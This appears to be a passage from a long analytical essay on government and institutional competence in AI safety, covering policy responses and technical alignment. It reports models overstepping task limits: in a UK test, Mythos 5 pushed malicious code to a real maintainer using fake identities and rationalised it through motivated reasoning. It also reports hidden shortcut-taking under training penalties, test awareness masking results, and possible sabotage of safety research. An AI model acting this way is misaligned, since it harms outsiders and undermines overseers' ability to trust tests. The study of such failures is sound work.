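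Another reader asked what it would look like if the US government did mind. Gooen listed six signs:

- politicians talk about AGI in public;
- intelligence officers turn up at AGI events and ask a lot of questions;
- security officials talk to AI companies and to people worried about AGI;
- early laws address AGI or similar general-purpose AI;
- agencies publish reports with detailed scenarios;
- governments hire promising people from the field.

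Nearly all of these have since happened, but a government could do most of them and still leave companies free to build whatever they like. Four levels are more useful for judging a response. Attention means that officials discuss the danger, hold meetings and commission reports. Expert capacity means that the government employs people who can test AI systems and understand the results. Binding rules are legal duties with penalties. Changed behaviour means that developers do something they wouldn't have done otherwise, and only this level makes anybody safer. Governments don't have to reach the levels in order, since they can change what companies do without passing a law.

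### Bletchley and the institutes

Less than two years after Gooen's question, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park. According to the UK government (2023), the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to a declaration about the risks of the most capable AI. The declaration mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm" but imposed no requirements.

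Ministers told the UK Parliament that in the months before the summit they had pressed leading developers to publish their safety policies. Several did, but Anthropic had already published a detailed policy in September, so we can't credit the summit with all of them. Britain also launched its AI Safety Institute, which it called the first in the world, and the United States announced its own.

The institutes hired well. Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the American institute in 2024. Jade Leung, whose thesis Belfield had recommended to Gooen in 2021, became the British institute's chief technology officer.

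At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risk below that level. The deadline was the Paris summit in February 2025, and several of the American companies published their policies only days before. But in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final statement. The organizers of the 2026 meeting in New Delhi called it the AI Impact Summit.

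The British and American AI safety institutes both dropped "safety" from their names in 2025. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February, with more emphasis on crime and national security and none on bias. The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June, and its new duties included resisting foreign regulation of American technology. But the British institute kept its staff and its access to companies' models, and it later produced the hacking tests whose results surprised its own testers. The latest British budget included another £500 million for testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The renaming was a real political signal, but money and access to models matter more for expert capacity.

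### Laws that bind developers

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first binding American rule on the most capable models. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months later.

Legislation has lasted better. California, New York and the European Union now have laws aimed at the companies that build the most capable models.

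| Law | Main duties | Largest fine | In effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the most serious risks, secure the model, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
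| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |

California's strictest duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. Even for the smallest of these, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, so the law works mainly by making companies publish their promises. It is also weaker than a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and allowed the state to sue over serious harm.

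The European law has harsher penalties and covers more than frontier models, including risky uses of AI such as screening job applicants. Most of the rules on those uses were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, in some cases until August 2028. This is a retreat, but the duties on developers of the most capable models, which are the ones relevant to losing control of AI, had already begun. Critics of European regulation and critics of the delay nonetheless both tend to treat the proposal as a retreat on AI safety in general.

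China has required security reviews of public chatbots since 2023, mostly to control what they tell people.

These laws require developers to look for dangers, take precautions and report what goes wrong, which helps governance. But none of them limits how capable a model a company may build, so companies still decide whether to hold back.

American state laws have also faced federal opposition. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

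### Washington changes course

Six months later, the same administration issued an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The order came about eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. Compliance was voluntary, and officials had no power to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

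In practice the government went further than the order. By late June it had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and was approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). In July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. The reposted report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), also includes a White House official's denial that it approves private companies' releases.

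This is the clearest case of a government changing what frontier developers do, and no statute required it. The extent of the change is hard to know because the rules are secret. The White House finished its testing framework in August but hadn't released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders don't know which models it covers or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The arrangement evidently hasn't stopped all such sharing, since the UK institute was still testing OpenAI's models in December.

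A secret and informal system can move quickly, but officials can also drop it quickly, and outsiders can't check whether officials are looking for the right dangers. Companies don't like it much either. Technology firms had counted heavily on Trump's hands-off approach, but by the end of June some of them wished for Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

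### A morally binding accord

On 29 September the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord came after models from several of these companies broke into outside systems during tests. On the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as a new era.

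*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The design is sensible, and banks have used something similar for years. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it and called it "a start".

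Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal policy. In October the force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the force told companies it would not tolerate late incident reports and began planning a system to collect them. Its first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

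In early December the six companies accepted end-of-month deadlines for forming an internal safety team, hiring an outside auditor and announcing a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls should follow by the end of January, when the companies also aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that these promises are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The dates make a broken promise easier to see, but a company could meet all of them before its auditor has found anything out.

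### Three bills and a leaked one

Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills got through committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, John Kennedy had a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Stanciuc found no timetable for a vote on any of them (2026, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describes Trump's opposition to regulation as an obstacle.

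By early December there were three stronger proposals, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding and sets no binding federal safety standards. The original July version had a Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, and was meant to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, which would make something like the White House's current practice law.

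The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, goes furthest of the three proposals and is the only one that directly addresses the pace of development. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use, and make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

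Most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into force, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately. That delay is more than twice the time between the UK institute's two hacking results. None of the three bills is law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027, when a new Congress begins, will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

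In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had drafted and been circulating in Congress. The bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates found the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress, and that Anthropic promised to rewrite a clause overriding some state laws. Perhaps the company thought a modest bill had a better chance of passing. But even a developer that argues for slowing down drafted a law that would be hard to use against developers, so legislators shouldn't leave the drafting to the industry.

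### Rules for winning a race

The toughest American rules on AI control who gets advanced chips. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to China since 2022, and companies that break the rules face criminal penalties. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 also requires licences for chips in data centres abroad that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. This rule closes a gap, since Chinese developers had been renting chips they couldn't buy.

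Even on chip exports to China, US policy has gone back and forth. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China one of its better chips in return for the US government getting a quarter of the revenue.

In October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft exempts technology that is already public and doesn't cover foreigners using a Chinese model through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The commerce ministry said one aim was to prevent misuse.

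Measures like these show that governments can bind very powerful companies when they want to. But each government is trying to slow the other's developers while leaving its own free, so the measures aren't restraint. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* quotes Trump instructing the force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World". Chip controls could still help safety if they gave the country in front enough of a lead to be careful. They could also convince the other side that it is in a race, which in Carlsmith's model makes rushing the better choice.

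### What happened when AI broke new ground in cryptography

Governments responded at close to full speed to an AI result in cryptography. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, a family of codes designed to withstand future quantum computers. Its model had found a much faster quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind these codes.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which also houses CAISI, had chosen lattice methods for its main new standards. A panel of cryptographers quickly concluded that the attack doesn't break them, though it expected the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST said that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

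The more worrying discoveries are unpublished. Hashim and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic had told the government about weaknesses in cryptography in current use, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) urged "immediate" action to upgrade. According to The New York Times, the agency also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with it. The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

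NIST could advise people to switch encryption methods because it had a replacement ready. It asked cryptographers for new methods in 2016 and published the first standards in 2024, although nobody had built a quantum computer that could break the old ones. This was highly competent preparation and, like the ozone treaty, an example of governments getting something right early. But NIST had advantages that an AI regulator lacks. Mathematicians could describe the danger precisely, and new encryption methods don't reduce anyone's profits.

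The NSA had less success when it asked a company to stop a line of research. Even an intelligence agency with an urgent security reason could only request restraint, not order it. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposes slowing such research at all, because nobody can assume the discoveries will stay with a few companies or in one country.

### Britain asks for a compact

On 29 November, the AI Security Institute wrote to the UK prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). The next day, Burnham told Parliament that AI might be close to improving itself without human direction, which he called a dangerous tipping point.

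Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree on a "Manchester Compact". Its principles are that humans should stay in control of AI, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check them, and people should use AI for good purposes. The Prime Minister's Office also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and offered other countries the institute's help in testing models.

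Negotiators haven't yet turned these principles into duties. Britain also has no law on frontier AI, although Burnham's party promised in 2024 to regulate the few companies that build the most powerful models.

### How far the response has gone

| Government action | Furthest level reached |
|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, 2023 | Attention, and some changed behaviour as companies published safety policies |
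| UK and US institutes | Expert capacity |
| Biden's executive order, 2023 | Binding rules, revoked in 2025 |
| Seoul summit, 2024 | Changed behaviour, by promise only |
| Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 and 2026 | Attention, much of it to investment |
| EU, California and New York laws | Binding rules, mostly about precautions and disclosure |
| US reviews of new models, 2026 | Changed behaviour, without a binding rule |
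| White House accord, 2026 | Attention, and perhaps changed behaviour once auditors start |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Attention |
| US chip controls | Binding rules and changed behaviour, aimed at a rival |
| China's draft export controls | Attention, until it adopts a final list |
| Response to the cryptography findings, 2026 | Expert capacity, and possibly some changed behaviour |
| Manchester Compact | Attention |

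An optimist can point out that every row describes something Gooen couldn't have known about in 2021. The White House responded to Mythos in about two months by reversing its own policy, and Shah thought that pace could be fast enough for AI. Governments have built testing bodies that understand the technology, and a few laws now apply to AI companies.

Pessimists answer that none of this stops anyone from building a system that nobody can control. Governments repealed, vetoed or postponed several of the stronger measures, and much of what changed developers' behaviour in 2026 depends on the goodwill of one administration, which also wants to win the AI race. The pessimists have the stronger case on restraint, but the optimists' evidence still refutes many people's belief that governments would be unable to notice the danger or find anyone who understood it.

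These uneven responses fit poorly with the idea of a single low level of competence. The US government hired capable testers and prepared new codes years ahead, yet it has no statute on frontier AI. Incentives explain this pattern better than general incompetence does. Testing costs little and threatens nobody's business, whereas binding rules cost powerful companies money and the president opposes them. Sandberg's rule that things are easy to ban when nobody really wants them fits Europe, which has few frontier developers to lose, but not California, which regulated frontier developers even though most of the leading ones are based there.

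### Whose predictions came true

Gooen was right that government indifference could end quickly. Of the six signs on the list, only the attendance of intelligence officers at AGI events is hard for outsiders to check. British government scientists published five detailed scenarios for 2030 before the Bletchley summit.

Belfield was right that governments would pay attention as the technology advanced, but "several decades" looks much too long. Within five years, a prime minister was warning of AI that could improve itself.

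In 2022 Soares saw little hope that governments would coordinate on AI. As he expected, there is still no binding international limit on AI development, but countries have cooperated on testing more than his argument would suggest.

Wei Dai's expectation that AI risk would become a partisan issue has mostly not come true. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, together pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their bill. There are some signs of partisanship, however. Basu describes Amodei as a bogeyman for Trump's movement, and only one of the three December proposals has a Republican sponsor.

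Manheim's predictions have a mixed record. The security side of government turned out to be quite willing to interfere with private business, and a defence undersecretary is now a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force. But Manheim also predicted that if governments had reliable data that aliens would arrive in ten years, they would respond "by fighting about it and commissioning studies", and the force did commission a report at its first official meeting.

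## How institutions affect technical work on alignment

Aligning an AI system requires someone to find a training method that makes it do what people intend, recognize that the method works and apply it properly. Organizations can fail at all of these. Alignment still looks like the requirement that depends least on institutions, because how well a company is run doesn't change whether the method itself works.

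In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind tried six treatments on twelve sailors with scurvy, and the two who ate oranges and lemons recovered best. He had found a cheap cure, but the Royal Navy didn't begin issuing lemon juice generally until 1795, almost 50 years later. Because nobody understood why the juice worked, the navy made the mistake of switching to limes in the 1860s. Limes contain much less vitamin C, and men on an Arctic expedition in 1875 came down with scurvy again.

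### From an idea to a trained model

Suppose a researcher thinks of a way to train AI agents to stay within the limits of their task. Before the idea protects anyone, somebody has to pay for the work, researchers have to choose it over other projects, someone has to test whether it works, managers have to accept it, and engineers have to use it correctly.

Funding may be the easiest kind of support for institutions to give alignment research. In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects in an alignment grants programme whose total funding had reached £27 million. Developers also employ their own alignment researchers, but they have a stronger commercial reason to pay for work that makes today's products more reliable than for work on faults that will appear only in future systems.

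Researchers may pick problems that give quick results, as academics who compete for citations do. Soares complained in 2022 that alignment was a tiny fraction of the AI field, and that most people working on it didn't seem to be trying to tackle the problems he considered lethal. He also thought researchers would need either the ability to build on one another's work or a great deal of time.

Tests of an AI model can miss important faults. In June 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5, a successor to the first Mythos model. The company judged the new model's behaviour roughly comparable to that of its Claude Opus 4.8 model and better than that of other developers' models, but warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve what a user wanted. Within two months of its release, Mythos 5 had behaved worse than any other model in a British government test.

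Managers may know about a fault and release the model anyway. After Anthropic's models got into real computer systems during security tests, the company published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), in which it blamed poor operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, but had not fixed them. Releasing the models may still have been reasonable, because the versions most customers use have safeguards that were off during the tests.

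Developers can make mistakes even when they use an accepted method. While developing the first Mythos model, Anthropic found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It didn't think the errors were dangerous at that model's level of ability, but admitted to "a standard of rigor that would be insufficient for more capable future models". It released a more capable model about two months after announcing the first Mythos model.

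If an idea had an 80% chance of getting through each of these five steps, and the steps were independent, it would have a 33% chance of getting through all five. A company with plenty of good ideas could tolerate losing two-thirds of them. Letting a bad idea through is more dangerous than losing a good one, because the company will think it has solved a problem that is still there.

### Telling real solutions from fake ones

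Soares requires an organization to tell real alignment solutions from fake ones under pressure, but its own experts may disagree about which are real. Soares adds that people who notice warning signs might need a lot of standing inside the organization before anyone acts on their warnings.

Suppose that 10 out of every 100 proposed solutions are real, and that a company's tests pass 90% of the real ones and 20% of the fakes. Nine real solutions and 18 fakes get through, so a solution that passes has a one in three chance of being real. If the pressure to launch a product makes the company lenient and it passes half the fakes, it would have twice as many solutions to announce, but the chance that each is real would fall to one in six.

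Mathematicians can largely avoid this problem when a computer can check their proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Nobody could have read it in that time, and nobody had to trust Alpöge, Claude or Anthropic. People still had to check that the theorem stated in Lean was the Riemann hypothesis, but the statement is far shorter than the proof.

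Alignment has no such checker, mainly because nobody knows how to state as a precise theorem that a model will do what its developers intend in every situation it might encounter. Computer scientists can prove narrower facts about small neural networks, for instance that slightly changing a picture won't change how the network labels it.

Developers therefore have to weigh evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Each of its four supporting arguments makes this "unlikely" or only "somewhat unlikely". Together they could justify "very unlikely" if they were independent, but much less so if they shared a weakness. One possible shared weakness, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

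The overall judgment can also change quickly. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because the summer's incidents had made the company less certain. This was an honest correction, but it shows that such a judgment, unlike a mathematical proof, can be weakened by new incidents.

Flying is very safe, even though aircraft engineers also rely on judgment. Airlines can learn from millions of flights, and regulators check manufacturers' arguments before an aircraft carries passengers. Carlsmith thinks AI companies should have to make safety cases at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that it should be illegal to proceed until a neutral third party certifies that they meet clear standards. He notes that this is vastly more than companies have to do now.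 At present, a company usually decides for itself whether its evidence is good enough, even though it would lose money from a delay.

### A penalty in the wrong place

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a failure at the last step, correct use in training. During one training run, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts also applied by accident to the reasoning the model wrote as it worked. Shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which on its own would have looked like a success. But the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

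To count unmentioned shortcuts, a company has to check what a model does as well as what it writes. If it had checked only the written reasoning, it could have concluded that the penalty had made the model more honest. Google published the figures itself, as an example of why it doesn't penalize what models write in their reasoning.

Anthropic has had a similar problem. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, highlights a statement in Anthropic's August report that the company had exposed its models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". Modern training runs have many parts, and the way one part connects to another can violate a rule that every researcher knows. Better procedures can catch such errors, which is one way institutional competence affects alignment.

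Companies don't always publish what they promised to. Fortune (2025) found that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a public account of a model's abilities and limitations, apparently breaking promises it had made to governments. Google answered that it had tested the model before release, which may well have been true, but nobody outside the company could check.

### The July 2026 test and its two reviews

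The incident in the British government test is the best-documented alignment failure so far, because both the tester and the developer investigated it. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks in which an AI agent had to find a protected piece of data. In 10 runs, agents took actions against real people and organizations on the open internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of its security team noticing unusual traffic.

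AISI openly acknowledged its mistakes. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. It had judged this an acceptable risk for earlier models and was too slow to reconsider as models improved. Its monitoring wasn't designed to follow runs in real time. Some instructions also contained an error that made the task look impossible within the rules. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in 7 of its 10 runs with faulty instructions. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the error can't be the whole explanation.

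AISI and Anthropic published separate reviews on 23 October. In AISI's review, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the attack in a simulation with no internet access. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the notes from which Mythos 5 resumed its work, showing that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, although when asked directly, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person. When they also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

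Mythos 5 often justified itself by arguing that the maintainer was simulated, and many of its reasons were bad. In some answers, it treated dates in 2026 as a sign that the setting was fake, though the year was 2026. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found favoured the conclusion that let Mythos 5 carry on, so they call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training rewarded such reasoning because it helps models finish tasks, but they lack the information about Anthropic's training needed to confirm this. Anthropic, which has that information, studied similar incidents and looked for the cause of the biased reasoning in its training, but could not find a single cause.

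Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see whether July's behaviour was a fluke.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
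| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in most of its runs, so its true rate could be higher. Even so, the table is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's view in June that Mythos 5 was about as well behaved as Opus 4.8 and better behaved than rivals' models. An overall assessment covers many kinds of behaviour, and a model can do well on average while doing very badly on one. Anthropic acknowledges that it is difficult to build tests that predict what models will do in the real world.

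Anthropic's later models look much better, but the two reviews disagree about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that improved training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models behaved well because they recognized the test. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in a test of alignment in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. In November, the forum writer cheema (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the problem was growing. In 43% of Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, readings of the model's internal activity linked awareness of being tested to a choice it made, compared with 32% for Opus 5. Cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much this awareness changes the results.

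This is an example of Soares's problem. Bad behaviour has almost disappeared from a test, and nobody knows whether the model has improved or the test has stopped working. A company that wants to release the model has an obvious reason to prefer to think the model has improved. To its credit, Anthropic publishes the awareness figures that cast doubt on that explanation.

OpenAI's models got worse on this test from one release to the next. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that, in testing before its release, Astra attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors. In 89% of runs Astra correctly stated in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated, so the 32% may not predict how it would act in the real world. AISI had also switched off the filters meant to block such activity.

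Preparing for outside review has already led a company to find an incident it had missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three incidents in which its models had got into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff found a fourth while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organization that tests AI models. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

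### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against a race to superintelligence, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. Five other companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or worse. No company got better than a D for existential safety, which covers companies' plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

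The grades are a year old, and a campaigning organization chose what to measure. They depend heavily on what companies publish or tell the graders, so they may reward good paperwork, as the pandemic preparedness scores may have done. Anthropic had the highest score, but its model behaved worst in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the test's limits in 9 of 43 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35. The low marks for existential safety are more informative, since a company with no published plan for controlling very capable AI probably doesn't have a good one.

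### The case that imperfect institutions are enough

Alignment may be easy enough for flawed companies to get right, since success depends on the difficulty of the problem as well as the competence of the company. The fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, released less than three months apart, suggests that at least some faults are easy to reduce. Anthropic also reports that biased reasoning has declined across its released models over time, even though it never found a single root cause. If that improvement is real, a company can fix things it doesn't fully understand, as the navy did when it used lemons against scurvy. The navy's later switch to limes shows the risk, because nobody knew which part of the cure they had to keep.

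A small team might also solve the problem. Governments need thousands of people to run a pandemic response, but a handful of researchers could develop a new training method that others could easily copy. This is a strong reason to think that finding a solution depends less on general competence than governing does, but a weaker reason to expect that developers will use it. They would adopt it out of self-interest if it made models more useful as well as safer. If it reduced performance or delayed their work by months, someone would have to convince them that it was worth it, without the kind of proof that Lean can check.

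### If AI does the research

AI systems may soon do much of the technical work on alignment. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended tasks in AI research. The model designed experiments, a fixed coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. The baseline for each task was the best attempt by any of 24 recruited human experts. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts, and the efficiency of the best models had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

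This result is remarkable because choosing experiments is supposed to take judgment that machines lack. It doesn't show that AI can run a whole research programme. Weeks earlier, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5.1, a different model, well below its human researchers and engineers in overall ability. But at the current rate of improvement, it would be unwise to assume that good experimenters will stay scarce for long.

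Carlsmith considers automated research extremely important because human alignment researchers are too few and too slow. He still thinks it matters how much time the AI researchers get. Suppose a project takes ten months, with eight for ideas and experiments and two for people to check the results. If AI did the first part ten times faster, the project would take 2.8 months, and checking would take up more than 70% of that time. A company in a race would then have a strong incentive to cut the checking.

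Faster research also gives fake solutions more chances to pass a company's tests. If a fake has a 20% chance of passing, and researchers try ten variants whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 89%. Human researchers can make the same mistake, but they can't try as many variants in a week. A company can protect itself by keeping some tests secret from whoever is doing the research and limiting how often it reuses them. Both measures slow the research, and managers decide whether to adopt them.

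AI systems might also do safety research dishonestly. AISI warns that misaligned systems doing this research could make later models less safe, perhaps in ways that are hard to detect. An early study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues), tested four leading models as coding assistants inside an AI company and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research, though two of Anthropic's models often refused to help with it. The absence of confirmed sabotage is reassuring about those models, but the models that would do most of the work in future will be much more capable.

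AI can do some of the checking too. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and Claude read those, which no human staff could have done. For good practical reasons, Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run their simulations and classify the results, including results about Opus 5 and related models. But a reviewer that shares a blind spot with the model it reviews adds much less safety than an independent one, and someone has to decide how much to trust it.

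With AI labour, research depends much less on institutions where a machine can check the answer, as it did with the Riemann hypothesis. For most questions about alignment, the work comes to depend instead on whoever designs the tests, decides what counts as passing and can delay a release when the results are unclear.

### How strongly alignment depends on institutions

Institutions matter most if alignment is moderately hard, because success then depends on noticing errors like Google's and refusing to accept good test results obtained for the wrong reason. If alignment is very easy, even careless companies will manage it, and if nobody can solve it in the time available, even the best-run company will fail. People who disagree about how much institutions matter for alignment may really be disagreeing about how hard it is.

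The competence involved is also fairly narrow. It belongs to a few companies and the organizations that test their models, and it has little to do with how well a country collects taxes or runs hospitals. AISI hired excellent people and still left internet access enabled. AISI describes that choice as common practice among testers, and Anthropic says all four incidents in its own review happened in tests built by the same outside partner. Shared habits and suppliers can therefore make safety efforts fail together even when each organization is capable.

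Institutional competence affects technical work on alignment, but less than it affects governance and restraint. It matters least for coming up with ideas and most for checking and applying them. Commercial pressure connects alignment, governance and restraint more clearly than general incompetence does, since the same competition that makes restraint difficult also leaves less time for checking. Giving independent testers access to training records and the power to delay a release would probably help alignment more than improving government across the board.

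## Whether a few competent actors are enough

A competent minority is a small group of well-placed actors who handle a problem well while most institutions do not. Such a minority can be enough if only one group needs to succeed, but a few excellent developers can't help much if a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described this difference for public goods, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays for them. Economists had usually assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. Under a best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, as when many laboratories seek a cure and one success is enough. Under a weakest-link rule, only the smallest contribution counts. If each landowner on a low island maintains a stretch of sea wall, the sea will come in over the lowest stretch.

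Safe AI involves both kinds of task.

| What the world needs | Whose effort decides the result |
|---|---|
| A method that aligns AI | The best research team, if others can recognize and copy its method |
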